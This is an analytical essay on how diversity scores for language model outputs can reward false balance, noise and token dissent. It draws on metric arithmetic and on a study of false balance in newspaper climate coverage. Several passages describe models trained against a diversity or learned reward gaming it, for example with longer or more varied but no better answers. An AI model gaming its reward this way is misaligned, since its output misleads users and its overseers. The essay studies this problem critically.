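# How diversity scores can reward false balance, noise and token dissent

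## What a diversity score measures and how it can mislead

A diversity score is a number meant to measure how varied a set of claims, answers or viewpoints is. Researchers who study language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, usually compute one by collecting many answers to the same request and measuring how much they differ. Developers can also train a model to raise the score. But some differences between answers help nobody learn anything, and a score may count them along with the useful ones.

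### Why people want more varied answers

Many people now ask the same few models their questions. If those models give similar answers, an idea they leave out will reach fewer readers than it did when people consulted different books and websites. Researchers fear this could end in knowledge collapse, which *Epistemic diversity across language models mitigates knowledge collapse* (Hodel and West, 2025) describes as a degradation to a narrow and inaccurate set of ideas. The problem could get worse with each generation of models, because text that models write ends up on the web and then in the training data of later models.

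Hodel and West tried this loop on a small scale. They divided a fixed body of text among one, two, four or sixteen copies of a model, had the copies write new text, pooled and reshuffled it, and retrained the copies on it. They repeated this ten times, measuring after each round how well the models predicted human-written text they had not been trained on. A single model trained on everything did best for the first few rounds, but four models did best on average over all ten. The main experiments used models of about 125 million parameters, thousands of times smaller than commercial ones, so the result is suggestive at most. But Hodel and West measured separately whether variety helped, which much of the work on diversity does not do.

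The best-known evidence that current models resemble one another comes from *Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025). For each of 100 open-ended requests of the kind that users type into chatbots, it collected 50 answers from every model tested. It measured the similarity between answers with an embedding model, which turns each text into a list of numbers so that texts with similar content get similar lists. Unrelated texts score near 0 and identical ones score 1. In 79 percent of cases, one model's answers to the same request had an average similarity above 0.8. For pairs of different models, the average ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. Two models from the same company returned the same sentence word for word when asked for a motto for a social media page about success and wealth.

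How alarming those figures are depends on the comparison. Jiang and colleagues reported a similarity of around 0.1 for answers to unrelated requests, though they describe it as only a guide to the scale. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) compared pairs of the same models' answers that responded to the same request with different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. Those pairs already had a median similarity of 0.70 to 0.72, and between 20 and 32 percent of them passed the 0.8 mark. Answering the same request does not fully explain the similarity, since the original same-request pairs pass that mark two to three times as often. But neither group has a usable set of human answers to the same requests. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect one, but suspected that language models had written most of the submissions.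 The concern about uniform output is therefore reasonable, but nobody has yet shown that models are more uniform than the people they might replace.

### What the numbers count

Much of the vocabulary for measuring diversity comes from ecology. *A survey of diversity quantification in natural language processing* (Estève, de Marneffe and colleagues, 2025) applies ecologists' distinctions to language research. Richness is the number of different categories present, however rare each one is, so a community with 20 species is richer than one with 10. Evenness is how equally the total is shared among the categories. Three species with 100 animals each are more even than three species with 150, 100 and 50. Some measures also include disparity, which is how different the categories are from each other, so that five bird species and five insect species count as more diverse than ten insect species.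 Hill numbers, a family of formulas from ecology, combine richness and evenness in a single figure.

For a language model, the "species" might be claims, viewpoints or groups of answers with the same meaning. The choice among these should depend on why variety is wanted, but often it doesn't. Estève and colleagues found that a large majority of the papers they examined endorse diversity without justifying it, and that the field uses about 80 measures under more than 100 names.

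The value of diversity depends on why someone wants it. Almost any new slogan helps a person looking for a company slogan, but a person trying to find out whether something is true benefits from differences in evidence, method or reasoning that can help people learn what is true. These differences can be called epistemic variety, which is a stricter idea than "epistemic diversity" as measured in earlier work. *What and Whose Knowledge?* (Wright, Masud and colleagues, 2025) uses that term for the diversity of claims about the world in a model's output, so a false claim adds to the total as readily as a true one.

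### Settled questions and questions of value

Uniform answers are sometimes desirable. A settled question is a factual question on which the evidence and the relevant experts overwhelmingly support one answer. One example is whether human activity is warming the climate. If fifty chatbot answers to that question are all "yes", their agreement is not a sign of a hivemind.

Informed people disagree about other climate questions, such as how much people living now should give up for people living in a century. The answer depends on values as well as facts, so giving two positions equal room may be fair. Some factual questions also remain open, such as how much rainfall will change in a particular region, and a spread of answers to them can reflect real uncertainty.

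When Jiang and colleagues built their collection of requests, they used a language model to sort users' queries into 26,070 open-ended ones, which allow many good answers, and 8,817 closed-ended ones. They measured similarity on the open-ended queries. A developer who applied the same score to every query would penalize a model for consistently answering closed-ended queries correctly. Sorting is difficult because a single request ("is climate policy worth the cost?") can contain a settled question, an open one and a question of value.

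### How sampling and training can raise a score

A language model writes one short piece of text at a time. At each step it assigns a probability to every possible next piece, and a program draws one at random according to those probabilities, so the same request can produce different answers. A setting called temperature adjusts the probabilities. Hodel and West write that temperature sampling makes output more diverse by flattening them.

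To apply a temperature *T*, the program raises each probability to the power 1/*T* and rescales the results so that they add up to one. Suppose a model gives "yes" a probability of 90 percent and "no" 10 percent. At a temperature of 2, the odds of nine to one become three to one, so "yes" falls to 75 percent and "no" rises to 25. The answers become more varied even though the evidence has not changed. Jiang and colleagues note that the text also tends to become incoherent at high temperatures.

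Reinforcement learning changes the model itself. The model produces a batch of answers, a reward function scores each one, and the training program adjusts the model to make answers like the high-scoring ones more probable. Repeating this many thousands of times raises whatever the reward function measures. Some developers have added a diversity reward, which raises the score of answers that differ from one another. Training then reinforces any difference that raises the score, and the model will usually produce easy differences before hard ones.

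Rewording a request can change a diversity score substantially. When Schaeffer and colleagues told models to write as a poet known for startling imagery, one measure of the number of independent directions in which answers varied more than tripled, from 13.8 to 44.8. The effective number of distinct ideas, as labelled by another language model, rose from 3.34 to 3.99, a difference that could be due to chance. The most common idea did become less dominant, so the new wording had some effect on content. But the share of answers that the labelling model could not assign to any idea also rose, from 20 percent to around 40 percent under the strongest rewordings, so it is unclear how much of the added variety a reader would recognise as new ideas.

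### Goodhart's law

The general problem is known as Goodhart's law, after the British economist Charles Goodhart. He observed in 1975 that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once people put pressure on it for control purposes, a remark that *Embedded Agency* (2019) quotes in discussing how optimisation goes wrong. The common wording, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure," comes from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern's *'Improving ratings'* (1997), which is about the auditing of British universities.

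There is more than one way for this to happen. *The Problem with Metrics is a Fundamental Problem for AI* (2020) summarises a list of four by David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant, and all four have a counterpart in diversity scores:

- Regressional: the score and the goal are not quite the same thing, so if a developer picks the highest-scoring of many models, part of its lead will be error in the score.
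- Extremal: a relationship that holds in the ordinary range breaks down at the extreme. Among ordinary essays, more varied wording may well go with more varied ideas, but the most varied wording possible is gibberish.
- Causal: the score and the goal go together only because something else produces both. Well-informed writers tend to mention more considerations, yet adding considerations to an essay does not make its writer well informed.
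- Adversarial: somebody sets out to game the score.

In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) distinguish a weak form of Goodhart's law, in which pushing the measure too far is useless for the goal, from a strong form, in which it is harmful. They prove that which form applies depends on how often the measure and the goal differ by a large amount. Padding a set of answers with paraphrases looks like the weak form, while leaving readers wrongly believing that experts are divided would be the strong form.

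### Three substitutes for variety

Suppose a researcher asks a model ten times whether human activity is warming the climate and counts the different positions in its answers, a measure called richness. All ten answers are yes, with reasons, so richness is one, the lowest possible value. There are at least three ways to raise it without telling a reader anything more about the climate.

One is false balance, which presents positions as closer in support than the evidence makes them. Five of the ten answers now say yes and five say no. Richness has doubled and evenness is perfect, but a reader would reasonably conclude that scientists are evenly split. Models do not necessarily produce false balance unprompted. *Robust for the Wrong Reasons* (2026) tested three open models with questions from users who signalled doubt about climate change, vaccines or evolution, and the models did not shift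 towards false balance. The pressure in that test came from the user's framing, though, so the result may not hold when models are rewarded for disagreement.

Noise is random variation that carries no information about the question. Suppose eight of ten answers are yes, one is a jumble of words and one is a recipe for soup. Richness is then three, higher than under false balance. *Evaluating the Evaluation of Diversity in Commonsense Generation* (Zhang, Peng and Bollegala, 2025) tested twelve real diversity measures, partly on sentences with randomly shuffled words, and found that measures based on overlapping words gave overly high scores even to nonsense. In one example, a word-overlap measure rated four near-identical sentences about a couple walking a dog as more diverse (0.593) than four sentences describing different situations (0.486). Measures based on meaning did better. The study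 compared the measures with a language model's ratings, which agreed with human judges about 81 percent of the time.

A designer can try to screen out noise. The score in *I've Seen How This Goes* (2026) multiplies a measure of surprise by a measure of coherence, and pure noise scores near the bottom, at 0.04 or 0.05 depending on the scoring model. But one of the two scoring models gave scrambled answers built on several templates a higher score (0.29) than coherent answers of several kinds (0.19).

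The last substitute is token dissent, a dissenting view that is included to meet a requirement and has no sincere advocate or no chance of affecting the result. Suppose nine answers explain the evidence for human-caused warming, and the tenth adds that "some people disagree" because an instruction called for an opposing view, but gives no argument. Richness is two, the same as in the five-to-five split, and only a measure that includes evenness would distinguish them.

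By contrast, ten answers can agree but rest on different evidence. One might cite thermometer records, another the chemical signature of carbon from fossil fuels, and another the cooling of the upper atmosphere while the lower atmosphere warms. These answers have plenty of epistemic variety, but the count of positions is still one. Counting claims instead would capture that variety, but it would also count ten invented claims as variety.

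None of this requires anyone to cheat. Of Manheim and Garrabrant's four mechanisms, only the adversarial one involves a party trying to game the measure. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives a hypothetical example of the causal kind: if being informative tends to make answers both longer and better, training against a learned reward can yield longer answers that are no better. According to the paper, its models were too weak to manipulate the reward on purpose. A newsroom can drift into false balance in a similar way when an editor who only wants to be fair asks reporters always to call the other side. Newspapers followed a norm of balance rather than a numerical target, though, so their history bears on AI training only by analogy.

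Broadcasters and committees have also tried to secure a range of views. As with the developers of language models, we can ask what they counted or required and what they got. When the result fell short of epistemic variety, we can also ask how they tried to fix it and whether the fix worked.

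## Counting the claims a language model makes

Wright and colleagues count claims rather than positions, so answers that take the same position but cite different evidence can still raise the diversity score. For the current version of their study, they put 155 topics to 27 language models from the Llama, Gemma, Qwen and OpenAI families, collected 1.7 million responses and split them into 70 million claims. The newest model is GPT-5, from August 2025, so the results do not cover models released in the past year.

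### From responses to clusters of claims

Thirty of the topics are general, such as democracy and renewable energy. The other 125 are mostly people and events from 12 countries, such as Nelson Mandela and the Berlin Wall. Each model answered 200 differently worded requests per topic, such as a request for an essay about it. Wright and colleagues removed requests for fiction, outlines and lists of references because they wanted statements about the world. The models answered once from memory and once with retrieval, where a program finds relevant web passages and adds them to the request.

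Another language model then read the responses three sentences at a time and listed the claims in them. The researchers tried three sets of instructions and chose the one whose claims best matched the original text, with an average rating of 4.69 out of 5. With those instructions, the model missed about one claim for every four passages. The rating measured only how faithfully the claims matched the response, so a claim that accurately repeated a mistake still received full marks.

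The next step was to group claims with the same meaning, so that a hundred rewordings of one fact count once. Embedding similarity, which some developers use as the basis for diversity rewards, is too imprecise for this. The sentence "Claude Shannon is the father of information theory" has a similarity of 0.94 to its own denial. Wright and colleagues therefore grouped two claims only if each implied the other, as "The capital of France is Paris" and "Paris is the capital of France" do. This test, called mutual entailment, came from *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues, 2024).

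Mutual entailment puts two claims in the same cluster only if each implies the other. The claim that a television service launched on 1 October 1998 implies that it launched in 1998, but the reverse does not hold, so the two claims go into different clusters. Farquhar and colleagues give this case as an example of their method going wrong. A model can therefore get a higher diversity score just by giving more detail in some answers than in others.

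To save computing time, the program compares each new claim with only the six most similar earlier ones. If a small model trained to detect entailment finds a match, the claim joins that cluster. Otherwise it starts a new one. A language model graded a sample of the results and rated the clusters' coherence 4.17 out of 5, but judged that about 14 percent of the unclustered claims it checked belonged in a nearby cluster. Grouping by embedding similarity alone cut that error to 0.4 percent but mixed more unlike claims, lowering the coherence score to 3.48.

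### From clusters to a score

Let *p* be the share of a model's claims on a topic that fall into a given cluster. The score, known as Hill-Shannon diversity, is

D = exp(−Σ *p* ln *p*)

where the sum runs over all the clusters. The expression inside the brackets is the Shannon entropy, a measure of how uncertain we would be about which cluster the next claim will fall into. Suppose a model's claims fall into three clusters with shares of 50, 25 and 25 percent. The entropy is 1.04, and raising *e* to that power gives a score of 2.83, slightly less than the 3 that three equally common claims would get.

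The exponential makes the numbers comparable. Jost (2006) points out in *Entropy and diversity* that a community of sixteen equally common species is, in the ordinary sense, twice as diverse as one of eight, but their entropies are 4 and 3 bits. The exponential turns these back into 16 and 8, the effective number of species in each community. Hodel and West use the same formula to count distinct models.

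A fair comparison also has to account for how much of each model's repertoire has been sampled. If one model can produce a few hundred distinct claims about a topic and another can produce many thousands, a sample of a thousand claims from each will capture nearly all of the first model's repertoire but only a small part of the second's, and would therefore understate the difference between them. Wright and colleagues correct for this using coverage, which Chiu and Chao (2016), in *Estimating and comparing microbial diversity in the presence of sequencing errors*, define as the fraction of individuals in a community that belong to species already in the sample. For a language model, coverage is the probability that the next claim falls into a cluster already in the sample.

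Nobody can observe coverage directly, but the rare clusters give an estimate. If a sample has *n* claims, *f*₁ clusters with one claim and *f*₂ clusters with two, then

coverage ≈ 1 − (*f*₁/*n*) × (*n* − 1)*f*₁ / ((*n* − 1)*f*₁ + 2*f*₂)

In a large sample the last fraction is usually close to one, so coverage is roughly one minus the share of claims that occur only once. With 1,000 claims, 100 single-claim clusters and 50 two-claim clusters, coverage is about 90 percent.

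Wright and colleagues estimate each model's coverage on a topic, take the lowest value, and discard claims from the other samples until their coverage falls to the same level. Comparing samples at equal coverage is standard advice in ecology. Roswell, Dushoff and Winfree (2021) argue that it gives more robust comparisons than using samples that took equal effort to collect.

The resulting score describes all the claims a model makes when many people ask about a topic. It does not measure how many viewpoints appear in a single answer, which other tests are meant to count.

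### Search, retrieval and model size

For comparison, Wright and colleagues ran the same procedure on up to 40 web pages per topic, which they found by searching Google for the topic's name. The pages scored 3,110 on average, about 19 percent higher than GPT-5, the highest-scoring model, at 2,621. The true gap in diversity is probably larger, because the search samples often had lower coverage than the models' samples and the procedure doesn't correct for that. Model scores rose from one generation to the next in every family except Qwen, and GPT-5 scored more than five times as high as GPT-4o.

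In a regression that allowed for differences between models, retrieval added 656.5 to the baseline score of 940 for answers from memory. The gain was larger for countries whose topics had more varied search results, with a correlation of 0.73 across 12 countries and the general topics. So retrieval seems to pass on the variety of its sources, and presumably their mistakes too.

Smaller models scored higher than larger ones. Small models (up to 8 billion parameters) scored 219 points above the baseline of 910 for medium-sized models, and large models (27 billion and up) scored 186 points below it. Wright and colleagues suggest that large models memorise more of their training text, and that this narrows what they write in response to different requests on the same topic.

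These findings are about how many different claims there are. The study did not check whether the claims were true, either in the models' responses or on the web pages. The paper acknowledges this limit and says that diversity should be considered together with factuality and relevance. The study also used the score only to measure models, and never trained one to raise it. A developer who trained a model to raise the score would need to know which changes in its output do so most easily.

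### How much a rare claim counts

Hill-Shannon diversity belongs to the family of Hill numbers, which share one formula:

D_q = (Σ *p*^*q*)^(1/(1−*q*))

The setting *q* determines how much rare claims count. At *q* = 0 every cluster counts the same regardless of size, which gives richness. At *q* = 1 the exponent would require dividing by zero, but the formula approaches exp(−Σ *p* ln *p*) as *q* approaches 1, so this limit, called Hill-Shannon diversity, is used instead. Jost shows that *q* = 1 weights each species by its frequency, while lower values disproportionately favour rare species and higher values favour common ones.

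*How to address sampling issues in biodiversity measurement?* (Roswell, 2021) describes Hill diversity more intuitively, as average rarity. A claim that makes up 1 percent of the total has a rarity of 100, one that makes up half has a rarity of 2, and the score is an average of these values over all the claims in the sample. At *q* = 0 it is the arithmetic average, which a few extreme values can raise a lot. Extreme values have less effect on the geometric average, used at *q* = 1, and less still on the harmonic average, used at *q* = 2.

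The table applies three settings to a single settled question, with invented shares for each way of answering it.

| How the claims divide | *q* = 0 | *q* = 1 | *q* = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One claim only | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Token dissent (99% and 1%) | 2 | 1.06 | 1.02 |
| Proportionate (97% and 3%) | 2 | 1.14 | 1.06 |
| Equal split (50% and 50%) | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Noise (90% on one claim, 100 stray claims at 0.1% each) | 101 | 2.19 | 1.23 |

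*Own arithmetic from the Hill formula. The proportionate row assumes that 97 percent of experts support one answer.*

Richness (*q* = 0) is the easiest setting to exploit. Token dissent raises the score as much as an equal split does, and stray claims multiply it by 101. At *q* = 2, stray claims and token dissent barely raise the score, but an equal split still gets the full 2. A developer who raised *q* to suppress noise would therefore leave false balance as the most effective way to inflate the score.

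Hill-Shannon diversity falls between the other two measures and can reward both noise and false balance. Noise scores slightly higher than the equal split, and the gap widens as the stray claims become more varied. If the same 10 percent were spread over 1,000 different stray claims, the score would be 2.76.

The correct answer on its own has the lowest score in every column. Reporting the two sides in proportion to their support also scores below an equal split at every *q* above zero. No value of *q* can reverse these rankings, because the formula uses only the shares of the clusters, not what the claims say or how much evidence supports them.

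A topic such as renewable energy contains thousands of claims, though, and only some of them answer settled questions. False balance on one settled question would hardly change the topic's score. If 1 percent of a model's claims on a topic state one settled fact, and the model starts denying that fact half the time, a score of 2,621 would rise by only about 18 points. The danger is greater when the model makes false claims across the topic.

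### How false claims can double the score

Suppose all of a model's claims on a topic are true and have a Hill-Shannon score of D. Someone then adds an equal number of false claims that are just as varied and share no clusters with the true ones. Each true cluster's share falls from *p* to *p*/2, and the false clusters make up half of the total.

Halving every share turns each ln *p* into ln *p* − ln 2, so the entropy, which is the average of −ln *p* over the mixture, rises by ln 2. The score is the exponential of the entropy, so it is multiplied by exp(ln 2) = 2 and becomes 2D, even though the mixture contains no new true claims.

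Ecologists consider this behaviour a strength of the measure. Jost imagines 50 equally common bird species in Costa Rica and 50 different ones in Indonesia, and a good measure should give the combined set a score of 100. The Hill formula has this property at every value of *q*, so changing *q* would not prevent the doubling. Equalising coverage would not prevent it either, because a mixture sampled twice as heavily as each half reaches about the same coverage as each half did alone, and its score is still double.

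The false claims can be simple denials. Because a claim and its denial go into different clusters, a model could double its score by denying each of its claims half the time.

Even if false claims make up only 10 percent of the total, the score rises by 38 percent when they are as varied as the true ones. A little over 4 percent would be enough to close the 19 percent gap between GPT-5 and web search. This does not mean that errors explain any of that gap, but the gap is small compared with the effect unchecked errors could have, and web pages contain errors too.

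### One-off errors and rare knowledge

Biologists who study microbes face a similar problem. They identify species from fragments of DNA, and a machine that misreads a fragment can make a common microbe look like a new species. The same misreading seldom happens twice, so most of these false species appear in the data exactly once, as a truly rare species does.

Chiu and Chao examined a sample of 9,988 viral DNA sequences from pig faeces. It seemed to contain 8,833 species, 8,025 of which occurred only once. They used the numbers of species seen two, three and four times, which errors are less likely to affect, to estimate that 2,831 species should have occurred once. This correction lowered the sample's Hill-Shannon score from 8,289 to 3,250, so more than half of the apparent diversity had probably come from errors. A higher *q* would have helped only a little, because in their estimates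 for the whole viral community the errors inflated the score about sixfold at *q* = 1 and more than fourfold at *q* = 2.

A language model can also make one-off errors. It might give a wrong date for a battle in one essay and a different wrong date in the next, and each would form its own cluster. These errors raise the score directly and also distort the estimate of coverage. The earlier sample had 1,000 claims and 90 percent coverage. If one-off errors replaced 100 of its repeated claims, 200 claims would appear only once, and estimated coverage would fall to about 80 percent, as if the model had much more rare knowledge left to sample. If that were the lowest coverage of any model on the topic, the procedure would discard claims from the more accurate models until their coverage matched it.

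Faults in the clustering have the same effect. When the program fails to recognise a reworded claim, the rewording becomes a single claim too.

Farquhar and colleagues use nearly the same calculation for the opposite purpose. They ask a model one question ten times, cluster the answers by mutual entailment and compute the entropy. The exponential of that entropy would be a Hill-Shannon score. High entropy is a sign that the model may be confabulating, their word for giving answers that are wrong and arbitrary. For example, when asked about the target of a cancer drug, a model sometimes named the right variant of a protein and sometimes a wrong one. Across 30 combinations of models and tasks, the method told a correct answer from an incorrect one 79 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. More recently, *SelfCheck-Eval* (2026) included a detector that treats unusual content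 across repeated answers as a sign of error, whereas the same content raises a diversity score.

Variation between essays is harder to interpret than variation between answers to one question. Farquhar and colleagues found that when a model rewrites a sentence in a biography, it may describe the person's family one time and their profession the next, and both descriptions can be true. Wright and colleagues asked for essays in 200 different ways, so a lot of the variety they found must be this harmless and useful kind.

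The distinction matters most for Wright and colleagues' result on model size. Small models can store less, so they probably have to guess more often. If their false claims were as varied as their true ones, an extra 5 or 6 percent of false claims would account for the whole difference between small and medium-sized models. When Wright and colleagues measured diversity by average embedding similarity, the effect of size disappeared. They conclude that embeddings are too coarse to detect differences in knowledge, but embeddings are also too coarse to register a wrong detail. A sentence calling Shannon the father of quantum theory has a similarity of 0.8 to the correct one, yet it starts a new cluster. We would therefore expect the effect to disappear whether small models knew more varied facts or got more details wrong.

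Researchers could find out by drawing single claims at random from small and large models and having people check them. They could also adapt the method Farquhar and colleagues used for biographies, which was to write questions that each claim would answer and put these to the model again. If the model gives a different answer each time, the claim was probably a guess. But this method wouldn't catch a misconception that the model repeats every time.

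The statistical correction used for DNA is quicker but less useful for claims. *A shortcut to sample coverage standardization in metabarcoding data provides new insights* (2025) applies it to insects by estimating how many single occurrences are surplus and deleting that many at random. This may give a better total, but it cannot identify the false claims, so a developer could not use it to decide which answers to reward.

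### Filtering claims against Wikipedia

Wright and colleagues do check claims against an outside source in one analysis, but their aim was to learn whether models reflect what English speakers write about a country or what its own people write. For eight countries, they split the English and local-language Wikipedia articles on each topic into claims, used GPT-5 to match these to the claims the models had made from memory, and computed the Hill-Shannon score from the matched claims only. In five countries the models reflected English Wikipedia significantly more than the local-language version, and in none did they reflect the local-language version significantly more.

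The same filter could serve as a quality gate, a rule that gives credit for diversity only to output that passes a test. It would work well against noise. In the last row of the table, none of the 100 stray claims would match an article, so the score would fall from 2.19 to 1. The filter would also remove flat denials of facts in the article and most invented facts.

False balance would be harder to catch. An encyclopedia article about a settled question often mentions that some people reject the answer. A model could repeat that statement in half of its claims, and each repetition would match the article. The filter would let this through, and token dissent too, because it affects which claims count but not how often a model makes them. A model that made two matched claims equally often would score 2, even if the article gave fifty paragraphs to one and a sentence to the other.

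The filter would also remove true claims that Wikipedia lacks, such as recent findings, specialist knowledge and local history that nobody has written up. People who worry about knowledge collapse especially want to keep such claims in circulation. The study shows how uneven the loss would be. Wright and colleagues limited the analysis to countries whose languages have one of the twenty most active Wikipedias, and had to leave out Saudi Arabia because the local-language articles on its topics contained so little. Training a model with this filter would not reward it for saying anything about those subjects that a thin article omits. On every subject, the model would score best by reciting the articles as evenly as possible.

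Using more reference sources would reduce these omissions but let in more errors. Another option is to remove only the claims that a reference contradicts and have a person check those that no reference mentions. This would protect rare knowledge better than a strict filter does, but it would require many more human judgments, because the unmentioned claims include both rare facts and one-off inventions.

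## Newspaper coverage of climate change

Journalists were debating false balance long before anyone measured the diversity of a chatbot's claims. Researchers have studied it most closely in coverage of climate change, coding thousands of newspaper articles by hand. The coverage spans three decades and includes a long period of false balance and a recovery from it, although the newspapers were not trying to raise a diversity score.

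### Why reporters gave both sides

The norm of balance requires a reporter covering a dispute to present legitimate spokespeople for the conflicting sides and give each roughly equal attention. *Balance as bias* (Boykoff and Boykoff, 2004), the best-known study of the subject, takes this definition from the media scholar Robert Entman. The norm developed as journalism became a profession. According to *Balance as bias, resolute on the retreat?* (McAllister, Daly and colleagues, 2021), standards such as accuracy and objectivity set professional newspapers apart from the partisan press. Balance still makes sense for a question like whether to raise a tax, because readers need to hear the best case for each side before they choose.

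Balance also saves work, because checking a claim about the temperature record takes time and training, while calling a second source may take a few minutes. Boykoff and Boykoff cite two earlier researchers, Dunwoody and Peters, who described balance as often "a surrogate for validity checks". A reporter who quotes both sides doesn't have to decide who is right and is hard to accuse of taking sides. Max Boykoff describes further pressures in Nieman Reports' *The Disconnect of News Reporting From Scientific Evidence*. More journalists worked as generalists as budgets shrank, and scientists' habit of speaking in probabilities was hard to turn into crisp news copy.

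The norm of balance leaves open which sides deserve a place. The sociologist Herbert Gans, whom Boykoff and Boykoff cite, observed that journalists usually pick the dominant, most widespread or most vocal positions and then present "both sides". A small, well-organised group can therefore get half of the attention by being vocal, without persuading many scientists.

### Four American newspapers, 1988–2002

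Boykoff and Boykoff studied four leading papers: the *Los Angeles Times*, *New York Times*, *Wall Street Journal* and *Washington Post*. They searched for the phrase "global warming" and left out editorials, opinion columns, letters and book reviews, which gave them 3,543 news articles from 1988 to 2002. They sampled 636 of these, taking articles at regular intervals in date order from a random starting point.

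In 340 of the sampled articles, they found something to code about whether humans contribute to global warming. They sorted these into four groups:

- 6 percent presented only the argument that humans contribute.
- 35 percent presented both sides but emphasised the human contribution. Boykoff and Boykoff considered this closest to what scientists were saying.
- 53 percent gave roughly equal attention to the human contribution and to the view that natural fluctuations alone could explain the warming.
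- 6 percent presented both sides but emphasised doubt about the human contribution.

The 53 percent applies only to articles that addressed the cause of warming. Balanced articles made up 28 percent of the whole sample.

One of the balanced articles, from the *Los Angeles Times* in 1992, first says that some scientists believe carbon dioxide is leading to dangerous overheating, and then says that sceptics see no evidence of warming beyond natural variation. Both statements may be accurate reports of what people said, but a reader can't tell from them how many scientists held each view or what evidence they had.

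In 1988 and 1989, most articles emphasised the human contribution to warming. From 1990, as scientists were becoming more confident, the share of balanced articles, which presented the science as evenly divided, was significantly higher than the scientific consensus warranted in every year to 2002. Boykoff and Boykoff attribute the change to the growing politicisation of the issue and to a small group of sceptical scientists and spokespeople who became regular sources. They also cite earlier research showing that government officials overtook scientists as the most-cited sources in 1989 and 1990.

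Boykoff and Boykoff judged all fifteen years of coverage against a single consensus, although scientists grew more confident over that period. They took this consensus mainly from the reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research. In its 1996 report, the IPCC described the human effect on climate as "discernible", a fairly cautious word. An evenly balanced article from 1990 is therefore a less clear case of false balance than one from 2002. The gap between coverage and the consensus was still statistically significant in 2002, though smaller than in most earlier years.

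### Facts and policy in one study

Boykoff and Boykoff also coded 367 articles that discussed what to do about global warming. They classed 78 percent as balanced between cautious or voluntary measures and urgent or mandatory ones. The rest were split almost evenly between the two. They considered this balance a bias too, arguing that scientists had agreed on the need for immediate and mandatory action.

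John Fleck objected to this in 2005 on his blog, Inkstain. He argued that the IPCC assembles evidence for policymakers, who then have to decide what to do and when. He saw no false balance in a story that quotes people for and against mandatory emissions cuts, because it is explaining a political debate. He disputed the paper's first example, a 2002 *Washington Post* story in which Bush administration officials cited scientific uncertainties as a reason for caution. The reporter was covering a policy conference and attributed the claim to the officials. A reader of the blog agreed that the paper had mixed up science and policy, but replied that the *Post* should still have corrected what the officials said about the science.

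Fleck is right that the choice of climate policy is partly a question of value, so the 78 percent figure is poor evidence of false balance. Max Boykoff later made the same distinction. Fleck noted in Inkstain's *Boykoff revisited* (2008) that a newer article by Boykoff treats the human contribution to warming as a matter of clear consensus and the seriousness of the threat as a judgment that deserves debate. Fleck's criticism does not undermine the 53 percent figure, and he accepted that the 2004 study had found significant problems in how journalists characterised the science.

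A diversity score could be affected by the same confusion if a developer treats "climate change" as a single topic when counting positions. A model can then score as well for giving several views on whether carbon dioxide warms the planet as for giving several views on carbon taxes.

### Did false balance fade?

Max Boykoff repeated the count for 2003 to 2006. According to McAllister and colleagues' summary, American papers still departed significantly from the consensus in 2003 and 2004, but the gap narrowed in 2005 and 2006. British papers showed no significant gap in any of the four years.

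McAllister, Boykoff and colleagues later extended the record to 2019. They searched 17 newspapers in the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand for "global warming" or "climate change" and found 246,320 articles. Six coders reviewed a random sample of 4,856, with two coding each article independently, and set aside 2,194 that took no discernible position on the causes of climate change. The table compares the remaining 2,662 articles with those in the earlier study.

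| How the article treated the cause of warming | Four US papers, 1988–2002 | 17 papers in five countries, 2005–2019 |
|---|---|---|
| Human causes only | 6% | under 1% |
| Mainly or significantly human causes | 35% | 90% |
| Human and natural causes on equal terms | 53% | 6% |
| Mainly natural causes, or doubt about human ones | 6% | 4% |

*Figures from Boykoff and Boykoff and McAllister and colleagues, rounded. The wording of the categories differs slightly between the studies.*

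Differences between the two samples could exaggerate the fall. The later study left out the *Los Angeles Times* and the *Wall Street Journal*, which together supplied 30 percent of the articles in the earlier one. This calculation assumes that relevant articles were spread across the papers in the same proportions as all articles. Even if every relevant article in those two papers had been balanced, about a third of those in the *New York Times* and the *Washington Post* would also have had to be balanced to reach 53 percent overall. In the later study, the balanced share was 7 percent at the *New York Times* and 4 percent at the *Washington Post*.

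McAllister and colleagues also included letters and editorials, which people usually write to argue for one side, so including them should lower the balanced share. But letters and editorials would have to make up almost nine tenths of the sample to lower that share from 53 to 6 percent by themselves. Both studies defined balance as roughly equal attention, and the share of sampled articles with a codable position was almost the same (53 and 55 percent). The decline in the United States therefore looks real, though its exact size is uncertain.

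The case for improvement rests on the percentages, because the later study's significance tests provide little evidence of it. Boykoff and Boykoff tested each year's coverage against the scientific consensus. McAllister and colleagues tested each year against the average of their own fifteen years, so their test would have shown no significant difference even if half of the articles had been falsely balanced in every year.

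Those percentages also varied by year and newspaper. Coverage was least accurate in 2010, when 82 percent of articles reflected the consensus, compared with 96 percent in 2015. Shortly before, hackers had released emails from climate scientists at the University of East Anglia, and governments had met in Copenhagen to negotiate a climate agreement. At Canada's *National Post*, the least accurate paper overall, 71 percent of articles reflected the consensus, 9 percent were falsely balanced, and 20 percent denied or played down the human role. Britain's *Daily Mail* and *Mail on Sunday* had a similar pattern. So some of the least accurate papers published more articles that denied or played down the human role than falsely balanced ones.

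Some articles that remained in the balanced group were also hard cases. One, from the London *Times* in 2014, reported that the physicist Richard Lindzen had told a parliamentary committee that climate change posed no risk to mankind, and then quoted the committee's chairman disputing his views. A reporter could hardly have covered the hearing without mentioning Lindzen, but the article could have told readers how few climate scientists agreed with him.

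### Counting people and press releases

Petersen, Vincent and Westerling (2019) reached less comforting conclusions in *Discrepancy in scientific authority and media visibility of climate change scientists*. They counted how often two groups of people appeared in about 100,000 articles from newspapers, news sites and blogs. The first group was 386 prominent contrarians, people known for publicly rejecting mainstream climate science or its conclusions. Their names came from the keynote speakers at a series of contrarian conferences, a contrarian report's lead authors, and the profiles on DeSmog, a website that tracks climate disinformation. The second group was the 386 most-cited scientists from a collection of about 200,000 research papers on climate change.

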